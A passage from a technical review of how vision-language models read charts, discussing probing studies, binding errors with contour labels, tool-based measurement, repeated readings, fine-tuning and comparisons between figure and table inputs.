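Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, concludes from failed patches that a signal in the middle layers does not influence a model's answer, but the experiment gives little support for this. Zhang examined wrong answers from three open models to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The method was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vectors into an answer as if that layer were the last. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the right answer led in some middle layer, yet patching those layers almost never corrected the output. But each patch came from a picture with the opposite correct answer,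 which was the wrong answer the model was already giving, so there was little reason to expect a correction. The signal itself is also doubtful. The right answer nearly always led in a middle layer when it was "yes" and almost never did when it was "no", so the middle layers may just have leaned toward "yes".

### Dots that the encoder locates and the model misreports

Tartaglini and colleagues applied both methods to FUGU, a test set of 768 scatter plots. Each plot has between one and sixteen points, and each point has its own combination of shape and color. Both axes run from 0 to 8 with every whole number labeled, and every point has whole-number coordinates, so the models never have to interpolate. The questions ask for the number of points, the coordinates of one point, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, and the average position.

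The three open models in the study struggled with the plots, which are about as easy as a chart can be. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point, but never when it had sixteen. When the researchers asked for the coordinates of every point, LLaMA-3.2 got 91% right on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded. Yet probes on the vision encoder recovered the coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three models.

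| Model | Coordinates a probe recovers from the encoder | Coordinates the model lists correctly | Score on all tasks, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 100% | 91%, falling to 20% | 54.2% → 77.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 100% | 60% at best, falling to 20% | 59.4% → 77.9% |
| InternVL3 14B | 100% | Near 100% even on crowded plots | 67.1% → 85.9% |

The perfect probe score is little evidence of precision, because a probe only had to choose among eight columns and eight rows. LLaMA-3.2's encoder divides a 560 by 560 pixel image into a 40 by 40 grid of patches, so if the axes took up three quarters of the image, neighboring positions were almost four patches apart. A probe could then locate every point from its patch alone. Reading 62.4 off the composting chart also requires information about position within a patch.

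A harder test suggests that encoders keep much of this information. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed models a short sloping line and a column of eleven dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The task resembles following a line across to a scale when reading a chart. The correct answer was the top dot. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was off by 4.2 dots on average when counting from the top and 5.6 when counting from the bottom, while a probe on its encoder was off by 0.7. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) found a similar gap for joint angles, with average errors of 6.1 degrees for a probe and 20.0 degrees for the model's text output.

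Such comparisons favor the probe, which is trained on the exact task, whereas Qwen2.5-VL answered without any training on it. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, gives the model the same advantage. After Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100,000 examples, accuracy on the coordinates of a single point rose from 64% to 92% in LLaMA-3.2, from 42% to 88% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 92% to 99% in InternVL3. Much of the gap between probe and output therefore came from the difference in training.

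Across all tasks, the gains were between 18 and 24 points, and none of the models reached the ceiling. The researchers see this as a sign of fundamental constraints in the architecture. That conclusion seems too strong, because all three models answered 98% to 99% of their training questions correctly but 78% to 86% of the test questions, and partial memorization of the training set would also produce that gap. More varied examples might have narrowed it. In the same study, GPT-5 gave the coordinates of a point correctly 100% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.6%, with no special training.

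### Whether the position gets lost on the way to the language model

FUGU's probes were less accurate on the language model's layers than on the encoder's. In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply, and in LLaMA-3.2 it climbed gradually without reaching the encoder's level. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the models lose the value in the hand-off between vision and language. But the encoder probes used the joined vectors of the whole image, while the language model probes used those of the words in the prompt. Low accuracy on the words could therefore mean that the position was still in the image's vectors but the model hadn't copied it to the words' vectors.

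Two later studies support that reading. Yoshida and colleagues probed the image tokens inside the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B and could recover about as much information after the adapter as before it, with little change through the later layers. Yet the same model named the direction of an arrow correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In Watanabe and colleagues' probes of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average error for the slope of the line was 2.23 degrees at the end of the encoder and 2.43 degrees in the vectors that the language model receives. In these models the adapter passes the information on nearly intact, and the errors arise when the language model has to find and use it.

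A simpler experiment in FUGU, without probes, gives better evidence of why answers are wrong. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a list of every point's coordinates, either the model's own list or the correct one. Correct lists substantially raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on most tasks, while the models' own lists helped much less and sometimes hurt. The accuracy of InternVL3, whose own lists were already nearly perfect, changed little. Because the two lists differed only in their coordinates, misread coordinates must have caused many of the wrong answers. *Chartography* (2026), Surge AI's paper on its test of professional charts, similarly concludes from reading wrong answers that the reasoning is usually sound and that errors often arise at the visual steps. This is weaker evidence than FUGU's experiment, which corrected the suspected cause and measured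 the change in accuracy.

LLaMA-3.2 did no better on distances with the correct coordinates than without them, and was typically off by one unit. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of calculating squares and square roots. Their prompt probably made these calculations harder, because the printed example includes an instruction to respond only with the answer, so the model can't write out the steps.

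Tartaglini and colleagues asked models about overall patterns in plots of 16 to 128 points: whether the correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, what type of curve fitted the points, and which point was an outlier. Supplying the correct coordinates lowered accuracy on all four tasks at every number of points. None of the models had listed coordinates unprompted on these tasks. A model with 128 pairs of numbers and no way to run code has to reconstruct a cluster from text, even though it is visible at a glance in the plot.

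### How a model gets a bar right

Niu and colleagues studied successful readings. They started with the 500 clean synthetic charts on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B were about 97% accurate, and made an altered copy of each. When they changed the bar's height or swapped two legend entries or two horizontal axis labels, the models read both versions correctly about 95% of the time. When they changed the vertical axis scale, the rate fell to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL and 85% for InternVL3.5. The patching experiments can't explain that drop, because they include only charts that both models read correctly before and after the change.

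One experiment changed a bar's height by one tick and then patched the vectors from different parts of the bar.

| Vectors copied from the original chart | R, Qwen2.5-VL | R, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the top, where the height changed | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| The body, which looks the same in both charts | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The top had the larger effect even though it covered fewer than half as many image tokens, as expected, since the pixels differ only there. The body's effect is more surprising. Some of it may come from tokens that straddle the edge between the two regions. But the encoder also mixes information between patches, so a token in the middle of a bar can carry information about where the bar ends. FUGU's patching experiments are consistent with this. Swapping the tokens that contained a dot always switched the answer in the encoder's first layer, but did so less often in deeper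 layers, because by then other tokens carried part of the information.

Another experiment traced how the language model uses the legend. In early layers, the vectors at the legend determined which bar the model read. In the middle layers their influence faded, and the vectors at the series name in the question became influential. To test whether these were two stages of one process, Niu and colleagues swapped the legend entries, restored the original legend vectors at an early layer, and then undid the restoration deeper in the model, only at the series name. R dropped from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL3.5. Undoing the restoration at the bar made no difference. So the models retrieve what the named series looks like and store the result at the series name in the question. This is a case of binding, and it suggests examining the vectors at the series name when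 binding fails.

The last experiment tested whether models combine a height with a scale, as the formula for a linear axis requires, or recognize whole charts. For example, if a bar reads 20, raising it by one tick gives 30, doubling the numbers on the axis gives 40, and doing both gives 60. The researchers took the bar's vectors from the chart that reads 30 and the axis vectors from the one that reads 40, and inserted both while the model processed the chart that reads 20. In a choice among the four values, InternVL3.5 preferred the combined answer, here 60, in 99.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 90.8%, although none of the three charts had that value. At least on clean bar charts, these models internally do something like measuring a height and converting it with a scale.

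### The right number on the wrong line

Kawakatsu and colleagues' contour plots make it possible to tell binding errors from guessing. Each point is inside nested closed lines, two of which are labeled with values, and the model must say whether the point is higher or lower than its surroundings. If the inner line is at 900 meters and the outer one at 890, the point is on a hill. A model that assigns the nearer number to the inner line will answer correctly when the labels are placed helpfully and incorrectly when they are placed misleadingly. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, scored 82% with helpful labels and 21% with misleading ones, so it was mostly following the nearest number.

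Enlarging the picture helped the commercial models but did not remove the error.

| Model | Helpful labels | Misleading labels | Misleading, image doubled | Misleading, magnified crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% | 84% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% | 89% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% | 63% | 81% |

In all seven open models that showed a clear drop, the drop remained after doubling. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99% on the crop, which shows the area around the point at three times the size. Enlarging the whole image by the same factor left it at 81%, so more pixels cannot explain the higher score. The crop also removes lines farther from the point, so the model may have done better because it had fewer lines to choose from.

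Instructions and examples did not help the open models with misleading labels. Kawakatsu and colleagues told the models that a number gives the value of the line it sits on, and gave them steps to follow and worked examples. With the examples, Gemma-4 31B improved from 73% to 90% on helpful labels but fell from 29% to 25% on misleading ones. The researchers also provided a tool that returned the true value of the innermost labeled line around any point. Gemma-4 sometimes went by the wrong number even after the tool had returned the correct one. It answered 71% of these questions correctly when the labels were helpful and 48% when they were misleading.

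The researchers also moved the misleading label farther away in steps. In six open models, accuracy generally improved gradually as the distance grew. A label two lines away misled the models about as much as one on the neighboring line, so the errors did not come only from reading the next line by mistake.

Probe results here differed from those in FUGU. In three open models, the correct answer was barely readable from the image tokens (59% at best, with 50% as chance) and, on misleading plots, not readable at all at the point where the model answers. The answer implied by the nearest label was readable there, with peak accuracy of 68% to 76%. The two results are compatible because a dot's position is a single property of one mark, while whether a plot shows a hill or a pit depends on two numbers, two lines and which number goes with which line. An encoder could represent all of these parts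 without representing their combination.

Fine-tuning on 20,000 contour plots nearly eliminated the error on new contour plots but mostly left it in place on other figures. In Qwen3.5 9B, the drop caused by misleading labels shrank from 36 points to between 0 and 5 on contour plots, depending on the training method. On scatter plots, it was 40 points before training and 38 or 42 after. By contrast, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report gains in *LegendBench* that carry over to data outside their own test. They tested whether models match legend entries to the right marks and trained models on the skills they lacked. The results may differ because legends look much the same on most charts, whereas moving from contour lines to scatter plots changes what the label belongs to.

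Binding also fails on published figures. In *CrossPanel* (2026), a test on scientific figures, a model asked to find a value for mice picked the human group instead, then followed the plot correctly to the wrong bar. On another question, the same model chose the right material but misread the temperature range as 150–200°C instead of 200–230°C. Telling a model which object to look at can fix the first kind of error but not the second.

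It is less clear how often misleading labels cause errors in practice. On 400 contour maps of Japanese terrain with a plotting library's default labels, 78% of the points enclosed by a labeled line had their nearest label on a line other than the innermost labeled one around them. But only 5.6% matched the experiment exactly, with the nearest label on the next labeled line outward. When Kawakatsu and colleagues tested ten open models at natural points with a misleading nearest label, only one did significantly worse than at other points.

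### Weighing the explanations

Images lose information when their resolution is too low. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which asks models to find inconsistencies in scientific papers, accuracy fell at 72 dots per inch, by up to 20.1% for InternVL3.5 38B and by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going from 144 to 300 dots per inch helped some models and hurt others. Resolution seems to matter only until the details are legible. The contour plots were already legible, so resolution does not fully explain binding errors. The plots don't show how much of the error in measuring small bars comes from shrunken images.

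**Encoding.** *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey, argues that the vision encoder is a primary bottleneck that loses fine spatial detail, especially with dense ticks and small markers. The probe results count against this for large, well-separated marks in a handful of open models. They don't settle it for denser charts with smaller markers, since none of these studies probed for heights to within 2% on a crowded logarithmic axis.

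A model's prior expectations may lead it to report what is usual instead of what is drawn. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested sixteen models, two of them commercial, on pictures with abnormal counts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on abnormal ones, mostly because models gave the normal count. People stayed above 97%. Because each abnormal picture has a normal counterpart, the drop is good causal evidence that expectations can override an image, but the study did not test charts. Stopping at the nearest labeled tick could be a similar habit, although nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

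Evidence from inside models on this point is weaker. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching the vectors of the whole input could push nine models away from the answer in the image but never toward it. This shows that correct answers depend on those vectors, but not whether using them better would fix the wrong answers. Watanabe and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and found that the correct answer for the top dot, "1", led in the middle layers before late layers replaced it with "5". They interpret this as a human-like bias overwriting a correct reading. But the correct answer in that experiment was always 1, which could simply be a common early guess for a number. Repeating the test with a stimulus that pointed at dot 7 would help distinguish between these explanations.

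**Hand-off to the language model.** Supplying coordinates in FUGU gave causal evidence that faulty extraction leads to wrong answers in two small models from 2024. Researchers have mostly inferred from probes where in the model extraction fails. Yoshida and colleagues, again in small models, also corrupted the vectors from which their probes could read a property, and this affected the answers for some properties of the diagrams. GPT-5 scored perfectly on FUGU's coordinates, so if the problem persists in the leading models, harder charts are needed to detect it.

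**Binding.** Kawakatsu and colleagues tested the causal effect of label position by moving a label while keeping every line and value fixed. Accuracy fell in all four commercial models they tried, including Claude Fable 5.2, which was released the same month as the study. The mechanism is known only from open models and simpler pictures. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces errors in finding a green T among other colored shapes to interference from objects that share its color or its shape. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports causal evidence, from an intervention on the internal codes for objects' positions, that degraded codes contribute to such errors when objects look alike. This could explain why models have trouble with a named dot in a volcano plot, where hundreds of dots differ only in position, but researchers have not yet run the experiment on one.

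## Reading pixels better by zooming, measuring, repeating and training

A chart image often contains more information than a model extracts from it, judging by the values that reviewers recovered from PlotGround's figures for Zhang and colleagues and by FUGU's probes of vision encoders. If better methods could close this gap, an agent would not need the chart's specification or help from whoever drew it. The same methods would also work on scans and old PDFs whose data nobody kept, where no structured interface can help.

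### Measuring with tools

The most direct approach is to give the model measuring tools. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025), a system from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, supplies GPT-4o with small programs that find legends, isolate bars, measure areas and convert pixels to values. GPT-4o answers directly if the chart has printed values. Otherwise, it works in a loop of up to 15 rounds. In each round it writes down what it needs next, calls one tool and looks at the result, which often includes a copy of the chart marked up by the tool.

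The model's instructions contain a worked example with a chart of GDP growth in five countries from 2016 to 2020. The chart has no printed values, and the task is to find India's growth in 2020.

1. The model copies out the title, the country names, the years and the tick labels, which run from 0 to 10.5.
2. A tool finds the legend, crops it and puts a number next to each entry.
3. The model sees that India's marker is number 5, and a second tool returns the marker's color.
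4. Another tool erases the title and legend, so that later steps cannot mistake them for bars.
5. A segmentation program divides the chart into regions and picks the bar that has India's color and stands above "2020". It is 180 pixels tall.
6. The last tool locates the ticks by text recognition and converts the height to 4.2%.

The tools do the interpolation and much of the binding. The model still has to copy the tick labels and pick the right legend number, and a mistake in either would make the answer wrong even if the measurement were perfect. A three-pixel error in the bar's height, by contrast, would change the answer by less than 2%.

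Kaur and colleagues tested the system on two public sets of chart questions and counted numerical answers as correct if they were within 5% of the true value. The table also includes results for o3, a later OpenAI model, which ran without the chart tools.

| System | ChartBench, all | ChartBench, no printed values | ChartX, all | ChartX, no printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 36.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
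| ChartAgent (with GPT-4o) | 71.4% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 83.4% | 76.6% | 78.8% | 71.1% |

The researchers emphasize gains over the best competing models on ChartBench of 16 points overall and 17 on charts without printed values. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the tools added 25 points on ChartBench's unlabeled charts but only 5 on ChartX's. ChartX has more charts on which the tools fail, with legends covering the bars, three or more vertical axes, or gridlines in the same color as the data.

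The tools helped most on charts that require several measurements. Accuracy rose from 10% to 82% on stacked horizontal bars, where the reader has to subtract one edge from another, and from 32% to 94% on ring charts. It did not change on radar charts or 3D bars, and it fell from 78% to 50% on ChartX's candlestick charts. Simple vertical bars improved from 73% to 88%, but Qwen2-VL, a small open model, scored 97% on them without tools. A measuring program's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the chart, and a model that reads well may not need one on easy charts.

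An ablation, which tests the system with components removed, shows that the measuring tools mattered more than the loop. On numerical questions about unlabeled charts, GPT-4o scored about 32% when it answered directly. In the loop, it scored 19.5% without tools, 20.5% with only general tools such as cropping and zooming, and 58.3% with the full set of chart tools. Extra rounds of reasoning evidently gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes unless each round added a new measurement.

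Plain o3 nevertheless beat ChartAgent on both sets. Kaur and colleagues suspect that o3 had seen the charts in training, because it sometimes reached the right answer through faulty steps or gave decimals that a person could hardly have read. On 125 new questions, ChartAgent scored 85.2%, GPT-5 74.7% and o3 62.9%. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because o3 and GPT-4o both scored 14 points lower than on ChartBench's unlabeled charts, and GPT-4o's training data ended before either set came out. ChartAgent scored 24 points higher, a larger gain than any other system tested on both the unlabeled and the new charts, so the new charts may have suited its tools.

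ChartAgent raised scores on unlabeled numerical questions by 12 to 28 points with four base models, all from 2024. A current model would have less to gain from the measuring tools, though it would probably use them more skillfully. ChartAgent was also slow and expensive, at about 125 seconds and 40 cents per question, while GPT-4o alone took about 12 seconds.

The tools draw on the chart, so the model can detect when one has outlined the wrong region. This part of the design is worth copying whatever the base model. The researchers inspected 30 runs, and half had an unsatisfactory tool result. The model detected all of these and recovered from 70% of them by changing a setting or trying another tool.

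### Combining repeated readings

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to read the chart several times and combine the results. This relies on errors differing between readings, and many do. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) ran TinyChart, a small model specialized in charts, 20 times on each of 1,000 charts. The table it extracted changed at least once for 99.4% of the charts, and the number of rows or columns changed for 49%.

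To combine tables, the method must first match their cells. It groups row and column labels by spelling, and two labels can share a group if they are at least 50% similar. On the composting chart, "Northgate" and "Southgate" differ in two of nine letters, so they are 78% similar and could be grouped together. They stay separate because a group can contain only one label from each table, and each label joins the group it matches best. The method discards any group that appears in fewer than 20% of the tables, which removes most invented rows.

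It then takes the median of each cell. If five readings of Northgate are 62, 63, 61, 62 and 26, the median is 62, while the average is 54.8. In a test with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, medians raised the score from 30.4 to 33.1, while averages raised it only to 30.5. Sampling stops when two updates in a row leave at least 95% of the cells within 1% of their previous values, or after 20 readings.

Berkane and colleagues built the 1,000 charts from World Bank data, with two or three countries per chart and no printed values. They scored each table from 0 to 100 by how well its labels and numbers matched the real ones.

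| Model | One reading | Combined readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| DePlot | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | not tested |

Combining readings improved all five models' scores by 0.8 to 8.1 points, but choosing a better model made far more difference. Combining readings from Seed 1.6 Flash cost $14.63 for the whole set, while a single reading of every chart by Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $11.09 and scored twice as high.

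The gains are small because a median cannot correct an error that the model repeats. If the model reports the nearest tick every time, the median is that tick. Making the model's output more random does not solve this. On these charts, Llama 4 Scout's combined tables were best at the least random setting, because added randomness worsened each reading by more than the median could correct.

The researchers conclude from their error breakdown that the main problem is reading numbers precisely, not the structure of the chart, but their figures only partly support this. Wrong labels accounted for at most 1.4% of the score, and wrong values for 19% to 40%. Missing data points accounted for 22% to 42%, and a table with missing points has a structural fault as well as a visual one. For Llama 4 Scout, the whole gain came from recovering missing points, while its value errors rose slightly.

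Structure seems to matter more on crowded charts. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a correctly structured table for 97% of 200 charts from ChartQA, an older test set. The World Bank charts have about seven times as many data points as ChartQA's. On a chart with 60 years of data for three countries, a model can easily skip a few years, and a reader of the table may not notice.

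Repeated readings also give a rough warning of unreliable values. Charts on which the readings disagreed more tended to have less accurate tables, with a rank correlation between −0.30 and −0.37. That is strong enough to help decide which charts to check first, but agreement between readings doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong value 20 times.

### Training for extraction

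Training can in principle correct the repeated errors. He et al. first checked that reading values was the skill to train. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.3% on average when values were printed on the chart and by 7.2% when they were not. Asking for one value at a time instead of the whole table did not help (7.4%).

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B in two stages. The first trained it to output the coordinates of a single mark, using 40,000 images with ordinary axes and 40,000 with circular ones. The second trained it to convert 50,000 complete charts into tables. The training changed the last four layers of the vision encoder, the adapter, and a small set of added weights in the language model, which together make up about 1.7% of the model.

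The test set contains 3,600 charts without printed values, 744 of them real and the rest synthetic. Each comes with a blank table for the model to fill in, so missing rows are less of a problem than in Berkane and colleagues' test. The error measure divides each error by the largest value in the chart:

error = |reading − true value| / largest value in the chart

This is more lenient on small values than the 5% rule. If the tallest bar on the composting chart is 80, reading Southgate's 5 as 9 counts as a 5% error, even though the reading is 80% too high.

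| Chart type | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before | After training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 13.7% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Line | 22.4% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Scatter | 8.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Pie | 14.6% | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Radar | 25.5% | 3.2% | 28.0% |
| All | 16.0% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

A 7-billion-parameter model thus had the lowest overall error of any model in the study, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained more accurate on bars and lines, the most common charts. The drop from 16.0% to 4.9% overstates how much the model's reading improved. An unusable table counted as a 100% error on all its values, and about one table in ten was unusable before training. By a rough calculation, unusable tables account for 9 of the 16 points. On the tables it completed, the model's error still fell substantially, from perhaps 7% or 8% to about 4%, and the improvement was much larger on radar charts.

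The overall error was 4.9% with both stages and 5.9% with the second stage alone. But the first stage helped only on bar and radar charts. On the other three chart types, the error was slightly higher with it.

It is also unclear how well the skill transfers to other charts. The second-stage charts came from the same generator as the synthetic 79% of the test. TinyChart, whose developers had used ChartQA's training charts, scored 95.2 on ChartQA but 28.6 on the World Bank charts. The two sets also differ in difficulty, because ChartQA's charts often print their values, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 88 on both. FUGU's fine-tuned models also did far better on their training questions than on new ones.

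He and colleagues collected typical failures from existing models on their test.

- At a sharp spike in a line chart, models often repeat the previous value or continue a smooth trend.
- A bar with a height of zero tends to corrupt its own value and the ones after it, as if the model had lost its place in the row.
- When axis labels exceed 100,000, models miscount the digits and give an answer ten times too large or too small.
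- Models overestimate small values near the center of a radar chart, and are less accurate on pie slices larger than half the pie.

Only some of these errors come from misreading the image. A model that misses a spike may be reporting what lines usually do, and one that adds a zero may have judged the height correctly. He and colleagues suggest training on more charts with zero values, but do not report whether their trained model still makes these errors.

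Even after training, the researchers do not consider the model reliable enough to work alone, so they tested it with people checking its output. Their program draws the extracted values on top of the chart as markers, and the user drags any misplaced ones. Twelve participants obtained values from real charts with pixel-level accuracy in about 31 seconds for six values and 33 seconds for fifteen. The number of values hardly affected the time because participants spent most of it marking the axes. This may already be good enough for someone who needs the numbers from a few dozen published charts, but an agent that has to read a dashboard every minute cannot rely on it.

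### Zooming in and thinking longer

Zooming should help when a model has received a shrunken image, provided the tool crops the original. In the earlier example of a 4K screenshot, shrinking could leave each token spanning 18.5 units of the composting chart's axis. A crop from the original restores the axis to its full 400 pixels, and enlarging that crop threefold reduces each token's span to 2.3 units. The crop has to include at least two ticks, or the model will have no scale for measuring the bar.

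The evidence on how much zooming helps is mixed. Cropping and zooming added one point for GPT-4o in ChartAgent's ablation, whereas a magnified crop nearly eliminated GPT-6.1 Sol's errors on the contour plots with misleading labels. The models are two years apart, and GPT-4o had to decide where to look, while the contour researchers chose the crop themselves. The contour question also required no interpolation, and a crop that removes distracting lines can fix binding without improving a model's interpolation.

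Many tests of tool use do not separate zooming from other help. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, compares o3 with and without a tool that can crop, zoom, rotate and run Python, and states explicitly that the comparison measures the tools as a whole. The distinction matters for charts because a model that can run Python can also count pixels, which resembles what ChartAgent's measuring programs do much more than zooming does.

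PRISMM-Bench's results suggest that raising the resolution of the whole image helps only until the details are legible. There is even less evidence that more reasoning time fixes misreading. On PlotGround, the model that generated the most text per question was far from the most accurate. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models, at their highest effort settings, on 85 visual problems. The problems are not charts, but many, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, require looking at one part of a picture after another. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The extra reasoning was far from sufficient, but without a comparison at lower effort, we can't tell whether it helped. Reasoning probably helps more when the model reads the values correctly and then has to do several steps of arithmetic.

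### Which failures each method can repair

The three kinds of failure described at the start call for different repairs.

| Method | Fact absent from the image | Fact present but misread | Values read correctly but misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tools | No | Yes, if the tool can isolate the mark | Partly, since a program does the arithmetic |
| Combined readings | No | Only errors that vary between readings | No, since the output is only a table |
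| Training for extraction | No | Yes, on charts like those in training | No |
| Zooming into the original | Only detail lost in shrinking | Sometimes, including binding errors | No |
| More reasoning | No | Little evidence | Probably |

Together, these methods could make a structured interface unnecessary for the cases in the middle column. There is good reason to think so for clean charts with visible, well-separated marks, especially since newer models read such charts better even without help.

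The first column is a harder limit. He and colleagues removed charts from their test when the marks overlapped too much for anyone to estimate the values. Real use still includes such charts, along with bars hidden by a filter and numbers that appear only on hovering. The failure may also be hard to spot. All sixteen models on PlotGround gave a number for every question, so an agent that asks for Southgate's share while another bar covers it may well get a plausible percentage.

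## The same question asked of a figure and of its data

To measure how much accuracy a model loses by working from pixels, researchers can ask it the same question twice, once with the chart and once with the numbers behind it, and keep everything else the same. A test that uses only the chart can't separate errors caused by the image from other errors. Published estimates of the loss range from 56 percentage points to less than zero, which means that models sometimes did better with the chart. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers supplied as data and how well the models could use it.

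### One agent with figures, tables or both

PlotGround suits this experiment because each question comes with both a published figure and the table behind it. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 500 of the questions to remove any mention of a figure. For example, a question about the point labeled CHAC1 in panel A became a question about how much the activity of the gene CHAC1 changed in a particular human cell line after six hours with a particular drug. The researchers dropped any question whose answer appeared in the paper's text.

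The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. For each question, it worked in a folder containing the paper's full text plus the figures, the supplementary data files, or both. It had to find the right figure or table itself.

| Files supplied with the text | Answers within ±5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | 40.8¢ | 139 seconds |
| Source tables | 97.4% | 11.3¢ | 51 seconds |
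| Both | 98.2% | 11.5¢ | 51 seconds |

Replacing the figures with tables reduced wrong answers from 50 to 13, and the runs cost a little over a quarter as much. The figure runs cost more because the agent took about 26 turns per question, repeatedly cropping and enlarging the panel. In most of these runs, it also used code to measure pixel positions in the image file.

That effort produced precise readings. Among the answers within 5%, the median error was 0.39% from figures and 0.001% from tables. On the composting chart, an error of 0.39% in Northgate's 62.37 would be about 0.24 units, or one pixel, which few users would notice. The more serious problem with figures was that one answer in ten was off by more than 5%. Some of those errors may have come from misreading an axis, and others from choosing the wrong mark or even the wrong figure.

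Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 74.4% on PlotGround from a single look at a shrunken figure. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the questions, their wording and the image sizes differ, but cropping and measuring probably closed much of the accuracy gap between taking a single look at the figure and reading the table.

The experiment somewhat favors the tables. Claude Code, running the same model, had earlier computed the reference answers from those tables, so an agent that picked the same rows would match the reference even if both were wrong. Human reviewers limited this problem by comparing the answers with the figures. More importantly, PlotGround leaves out panels that can't be rebuilt from a table with simple operations. If a figure required a long statistical analysis, an agent with the raw data would have to repeat that analysis, and the figure might be the easier source.

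When the agent had both figures and source tables, it opened a table for 492 of the 500 questions and a figure for only 20. For 13 of those 20, it also used the table, usually first. Its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher than with tables alone, a difference of only four questions that could be due to chance.

### Figures that disagree with their own data

An agent that almost never opens the figure won't notice when the figure and the table disagree, as they did in the eight cases that Zhang and colleagues left out of PlotGround. The bar that ended at about 7.7 instead of 8.28 was on an axis that stopped at 8, but the axis limit doesn't explain the difference, because a bar cut off there would have reached 8. In another paper, a survival plot shows one genetic group of animals dying out first, while the deposited records imply that a different group did. The researchers could not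 determine from the papers and data files why the versions differed.

For such papers, reading the figure is a useful check on the table. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched all eight figures, so a program that compared them with the tables could have flagged the discrepancies. But a less accurate model would raise many false alarms. Eight of the 1,205 candidate questions had problems, or about 7 per 1,000. A model that misreads one figure in eight by more than 5% would wrongly flag about 125 per 1,000, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose which figures a person should check.

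Real discrepancies are probably more common than 7 per 1,000, because the pipeline's automatic check for large gaps between figure and table would have removed the worst mismatches before reviewers saw them.

A model given both a figure and its data may not compare them. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of correct numbers together with a plot of different data. The models did worse than with the numbers alone, and in one set of 800 trials they mentioned the mismatch only seven times. The wrong plot affected these models' answers, whereas PlotGround's agent nearly always relied on the table. An agent meant to catch discrepancies probably needs an explicit instruction to read both forms and compare them.

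### The specification of a redrawn chart

In April 2026, Lu and colleagues tried something like giving an agent a chart's specification, and accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 80.6%. This is surprising because the specification contains the same numbers as a table, so it ought to help about as much.

Their system, Introspective and Interactive Visual Grounding (IVG), gives an agent tools for working with Plotly charts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Introspection returns the chart's full specification, including every value. Interaction lets the agent zoom, hide a line by clicking its legend entry, or select a region. An agent can combine the two to find out whether two lines cross, by zooming in where they come close, noting the exact axis range there, and looking up only the values in that range.

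The accompanying test, iPlotBench, has 500 computer-generated line, bar and pie charts and 6,706 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Lu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with no tools, with interaction only, with introspection only, and with both.

However, the agent received only a picture of the original chart, not its specification. It redrew the chart in Plotly, then answered questions with access to the specification of its own copy. Suppose it misread Southgate's bar as 9 instead of 5 and redrew it at 9. Introspection would then return exactly 9, and the misreading would look like precise data.

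The agent without tools also had to write out a specification of the chart, and it answered the questions in the same conversation, so it could already consult its own numbers. Introspection mostly returned information the agent had produced itself, which helps explain why it added so little. The experiment measures the value of rereading and inspecting one's own copy of a chart, and provides little evidence of how much an agent would gain from the original specification.

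The last three columns below cover only the charts that the agent had redrawn well.

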